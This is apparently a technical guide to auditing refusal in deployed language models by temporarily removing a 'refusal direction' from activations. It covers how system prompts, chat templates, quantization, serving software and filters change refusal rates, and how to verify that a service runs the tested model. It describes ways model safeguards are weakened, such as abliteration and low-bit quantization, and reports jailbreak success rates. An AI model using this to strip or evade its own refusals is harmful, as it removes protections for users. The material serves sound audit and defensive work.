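An auditor who tested Llama 2 7B without its system prompt would conclude that its refusals depend heavily on the direction. But when the prompt was included, the model still refused most of the requests, even though its weights were the same.

Llama 2's default prompt tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's only tells it to be a helpful assistant. That difference in wording doesn't explain the result, because giving Qwen 7B the Llama 2 prompt lowered the success rate only from 79.2% to 75.5%. When Arditi and colleagues tried 12 system prompts on both 7B models, the success rate averaged 30.0% in Llama 2 (standard deviation 23.3 points) and 76.7% in Qwen (standard deviation 5.9 points). Llama 2 seems more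 sensitive to system prompts in general.

The system prompt may give Llama 2 a second way to refuse, or it may change the activations so much that a direction computed without it no longer works. The second explanation is plausible because the study's listed chat templates contain no system prompt. An auditor can test it by recomputing the direction with the deployed prompt. If the new direction passes and the old one fails, the old one was wrong for this configuration.

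Where business customers write their own system prompts, one prompt can't represent the whole deployment. The auditor should test several and report each result separately.

### The chat template

Errors in the template can weaken refusal before the auditor intervenes. When Zhao and colleagues left out the post-instruction tokens, the refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B, from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2 7B, and from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2 7B.

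Smaller errors are easier to miss. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) compared two ordinary models with public copies altered to stop refusing. The models predicted whether Warsaw stocks would rise or fall, and the faults he found distorted those predictions. The same faults could easily distort a refusal count too.

Fafuła computed a hash of every weight file, configuration file, tokenizer and chat template, and compared the two copies of each model. He also checked the final prompts against the logged number of tokens in each request. The altered Gemma copy had an outdated template, which wrapped the system prompt in brackets and quotation marks and turned its line breaks into visible characters. He discarded that run and collected all 5,400 predictions again with the correct template. The main effect, a shift towards optimistic predictions, was stronger in the new run.

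The two Qwen copies also had different template files, but the files produced identical prompts. The token counts matched in all 1,080 comparisons. A mismatched hash is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove a fault. Different prompts can have the same number of tokens, so an auditor with internal access should compare the tokens themselves.

### Numerical precision

Providers often quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. This can make it refuse more or less often, depending on the model. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, gave three small models 400 jailbreak prompts. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of them at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits, while the other two models showed no significant change. In a second test, which supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, 4-bit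 Qwen2.5 3B continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original.

The number of bits per weight doesn't predict the change either. Kaya tested two copies of Qwen2.5 3B with the same number of bits per weight but made with different software, and only one behaved differently from the original.

Ordinary benchmarks may not reveal that quantization has changed how often a model refuses. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5 7B kept its multiple-choice accuracy better than the other four models, but at 4 bits its refusal rate on harmful medical requests fell from 37.3% to 30.7%. A stable refusal direction isn't enough evidence that refusal behaviour is unchanged either. Kaya cites earlier work in which the direction after quantization had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original. In his own models, 4-bit rounding moved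 activations along the direction even in copies whose behaviour hadn't changed.

Quantization can also affect the key-value cache, where serving software keeps attention's intermediate results for earlier tokens. This setting leaves the weight files unchanged, so comparing hashes can't detect it. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) gives refusal rates on 320 HarmBench prompts:

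| Model | Normal cache | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 51.9% | 50.6% | 49.7% | 32.8% | 16.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.8% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 71.6% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 76.6% | 34.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.6% | 33.8% | 33.4% | 32.2% | 18.4% |

Quantizing to 4 bits barely changes the overall refusal rate, but it changes which prompts the model refuses. Mistral stopped refusing 20.2% of the prompts it had refused before, or about 23 of 114. Its total number of refusals fell by only 7, so it must have started refusing about 16 others. An auditor who selects prompts the model refuses at one precision and runs the removal test at another would attribute some of these changes to removing the direction.

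A mismatch between two quantized copies can produce a false finding. In an earlier pilot, Fafuła compared an ordinary model with an altered one, each compressed to 4 bits by a different tool. The altered model seemed to express less doubt. He discovered the mismatch when he traced the origin of each copy, and he repeated the work with uncompressed models. In Gemma the finding reversed, and the share of low-confidence predictions was 16% in the ordinary model and 30% in the altered one. The pilot had other faults, including a locally patched template, so the quantization mismatch may not be the only cause.

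Testing at the deployed precision means matching the cache as well as the weights.

### Serving software and sampling

The same weights can behave differently in different serving software. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five models on six serving programs with the same prompts and settings. On JailbreakBench, the success rate of attacks on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B varied by 8.9 percentage points between programs, while Llama 3.1 8B resisted the attacks consistently.

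Some of the largest differences on other benchmarks came from hidden defaults. The program Ollama added a start token to the prompt, even when set to leave the prompt unchanged, and penalised repeated words. On a mathematics test, the DeepSeek model scored 61.9% in Ollama and 78.5% in the reference software. Removing the extra token raised the score by 7.4 points, and turning off the penalty raised it by 11.7. Rounding caused smaller differences, which Pape and colleagues consider impractical to eliminate.

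This matters because the auditor's code for altering activations may not work in the software that serves customers. In that case the auditor should run the unaltered model in both programs, on the same prompts, and compare the refusals. Some labels will differ by chance. Even an 8-bit copy with nearly unchanged predictions changed 3% to 10% of the labels in Kaya's study, without a significant change in the overall rate. Suppose 40 of 400 labels differ. If each difference is equally likely to go either way, the two refusal rates will be within about 3 percentage points of each other 95% of the time:

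$$\frac{1.96\sqrt{40}}{400} = 0.031$$

A larger gap suggests that the test software doesn't reproduce the service.

Most published tests pick the most probable token at every step, while deployed models usually sample. If a model has a 55% chance of refusing a prompt and a 45% chance of answering it, always picking the likelier opening produces a refusal every time, but customers see an answer nearly half the time. The auditor can run the main test without sampling, so that the results are repeatable, and add several sampled replies per prompt at the service's own settings.

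### Refusals by the model and blocks by a filter

A filter is a separate classifier or rule that can stop a request before the model sees it, or a reply before the user does. Removing a direction from the chat model doesn't affect the filters. Suppose an auditor sends 100 harmful requests to a service with both kinds of filter:

| Outcome | Normal model | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter stops the request | 60 | 60 |
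| Model refuses | 30 | 2 |
| Output filter stops the reply | 6 | 30 |
| User gets an answer | 4 | 8 |

Among the 40 requests that reached the model, refusals fell from 30 in the first run to 2 in the second. The service as a whole declined 96 requests in the first run and 92 in the second, so from outside, removal seems to have done almost nothing. Outside measurements could also make a model seem to refuse far more than it does, since a service could decline 95% of harmful requests even if its model refused hardly any.

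In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) at Singapore's government technology agency recommend testing a whole application as a black box, with its system prompt, document retrieval and filters in place. They tested two public chatbots this way. The method is sensible for finding out what users can get from a service, but it can't show why a request failed.

The refusal check therefore needs two sets of runs. In the first, the auditor turns the filters off and sends every prompt straight to the model, keeping the deployed system prompt and any retrieved documents. In the second, the filters are on and the model is unaltered. The second set requires the service's internal logs, because a filter's stock message can look the same as the model's own refusal. The report should give the refusal rate for each set, plus the model's refusal rate on prompts that pass the input filter,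 since only those reach the model in service.

### Evidence that the service runs the tested model

Matching hashes show that the auditor's weight files are identical to the provider's. But the service may have loaded different files, so the auditor also needs evidence from the running service.

Replies alone give limited evidence about which model is deployed. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish text by full-precision models from text by 8-bit copies, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. Comparing replies word for word doesn't work either, because in 100 queries, replies from commercial services never exactly matched replies from the same model on the researchers' own machines, even with the most probable token chosen every time.

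A newer method can detect a different model more reliably. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, score each reply by how surprising it is to the claimed model:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprise of token $t$ (the negative log of its probability), and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of that surprise if the claimed model had written the token. Honest providers use different sampling settings, which shift all the scores together. The method corrects for this by fitting one temperature to the whole batch, then counts the replies that still score above 3.

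With 200 requests, the method flagged 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a service secretly sent 10% of requests to a different model, the method detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It flagged a service that added its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. However, services using 4-bit weights almost always passed audits with short replies, and in one setting the method almost never detected the previous version of the same model.

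If the provider cooperates, the auditor can run much more sensitive checks. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) relies on sampling being nearly repeatable when both sides use the same random seed. The auditor feeds the service's reply through a trusted copy of the model and measures how far each token scores below the one the copy would have chosen. More than 98% of tokens normally match exactly, so even small deviations add up to a clear signal. In a second method, the service also sends a compressed fingerprint of its activations, which the auditor compares with the copy's.

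Secure hardware can attest to which code and weights are running. Cai and colleagues consider this the most robust option, but the auditor has to trust the manufacturer and needs a verified reference for the software and weights. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation is correct without revealing the weights. This removes the need to trust the hardware, but it is far too slow.

| Check | What it can establish | Main gap | Reported cost |
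|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes of weight files | The files are identical | The service may load others | Very little computing time |
| Scoring replies (Mei and colleagues) | A different model isn't writing many of the replies | Often misses 4-bit weights | 200 requests, under $0.16 and 2 to 8 minutes on one GPU |
| Shared random seed (Karvonen and colleagues) | The weights, precision and sampling match | Provider must accept seeds | About 300 tokens to detect 4-bit weights, and usually 1,000 to 5,000 for an 8-bit cache |
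| Activation fingerprints (Karvonen and colleagues) | The activations match the claimed model | Doesn't cover sampling | 2 tokens to detect 4-bit weights |
| Secure hardware (Cai and colleagues) | Approved code and weights are loaded | Needs special hardware | 3% to 15% less output per second |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The computation is correct | Impractical at present | About 41 days for 2,000 tokens from a 13-billion-parameter model |

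Activation fingerprints suit a refusal audit because the auditor already has access to activations and a trusted copy of the model. But a provider that recognises audit requests could send only those to the correct model. The auditor should also send some requests through an ordinary customer account, mixed with everyday questions, and check those replies with a shared seed or by scoring them.

### Who runs the check and what happens to the altered model

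Anyone can run the check on downloadable weights. If the model is closed, its developer can either run the check alone or admit an outside auditor. An auditor is preferable because a developer working alone could choose prompts or a direction that gave the result it wanted. As a compromise, the developer's engineers can operate the machines while the auditor supplies the code and keeps the test prompts secret until the run.

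The access agreement should let the auditor:

- read and alter activations in the deployed configuration
- turn the filters off, and see which component produced each reply
- compute hashes of the weight files and inspect the exact tokens sent to the model
- send requests through an ordinary customer account

The direction is removed only temporarily, so the check never requires saving an altered model. It is safest to run the test in a temporary process with no network connection and no permission to write weight files. When the test ends, the auditor closes the process, deletes the harmful replies once people have validated the labels, and has a second person confirm both steps. If the software does write an altered copy to disk, the log should record everywhere it was stored and that it was deleted. Access to the stored direction should also be restricted, since it would be useful to anyone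 who stole the weights.

Finally, the auditor should confirm that the service's weight hashes haven't changed and that the refusal rate has returned to normal. An altered model left in service by mistake could stop refusing, and its other answers could change too. In Fafuła's study, the altered copies predicted rising stocks 7.4 and 12.2 percentage points more often than the originals, which had never refused the task.

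### The audit record

Researchers often omit the details that someone else would need to repeat a test. Pape and colleagues found 2,257 papers that ran language models locally and offered no code, and only 36% of them named the serving software. They recommend reporting the software and its version, the exact model file and precision, the hardware, the sampling settings, the handling of the chat template and any optimisation settings. A refusal audit should record all of these, and also:

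- hashes of the weights, template, system prompt and prompt files
- the precision of the key-value cache
- the filters, their versions and whether each was on
- the direction, its layer and token position, and the rule that selected it
- the control directions and the random seeds
- the scorer, its exact instructions and the human labels
- the plan and thresholds, with the date the auditor fixed them
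- the label for every prompt in every run, not just the totals

The record should list every departure from the plan. Fafuła, for example, promised to finalize a list of doubt words before collecting data but wrote it afterwards. He disclosed this and reported the results that relied on the list as exploratory.

The direction and any unpublished test prompts should stay private. The auditor can publish hashes of both, along with the settings and totals, and keep the files in a restricted archive for a second auditor.

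### When to test again

The evidence on each component suggests which changes should trigger a new test:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights or further training | The full check, including a new search for the direction |
| New precision for the weights or cache | Baseline refusal, removal and addition |
| New chat template | The full check, because the token positions may have changed |
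| New system prompt | Baseline refusal, removal and addition, with a new direction if the old one fails |
| New serving software or sampling settings | The comparison of normal refusal rates, then the rest if they differ |
| New or updated filter | The runs with filters on |

Providers sometimes change these components without announcing it. Between audits, the auditor can send a fixed set of several hundred prompts through a customer account each month and compare the refusals with the stored labels. A few changed labels are normal, so the auditor should follow up when the overall refusal rate shifts by more than chance would explain. The auditor should also follow up when an identity check fails, because a service can switch models without changing how often it refuses.
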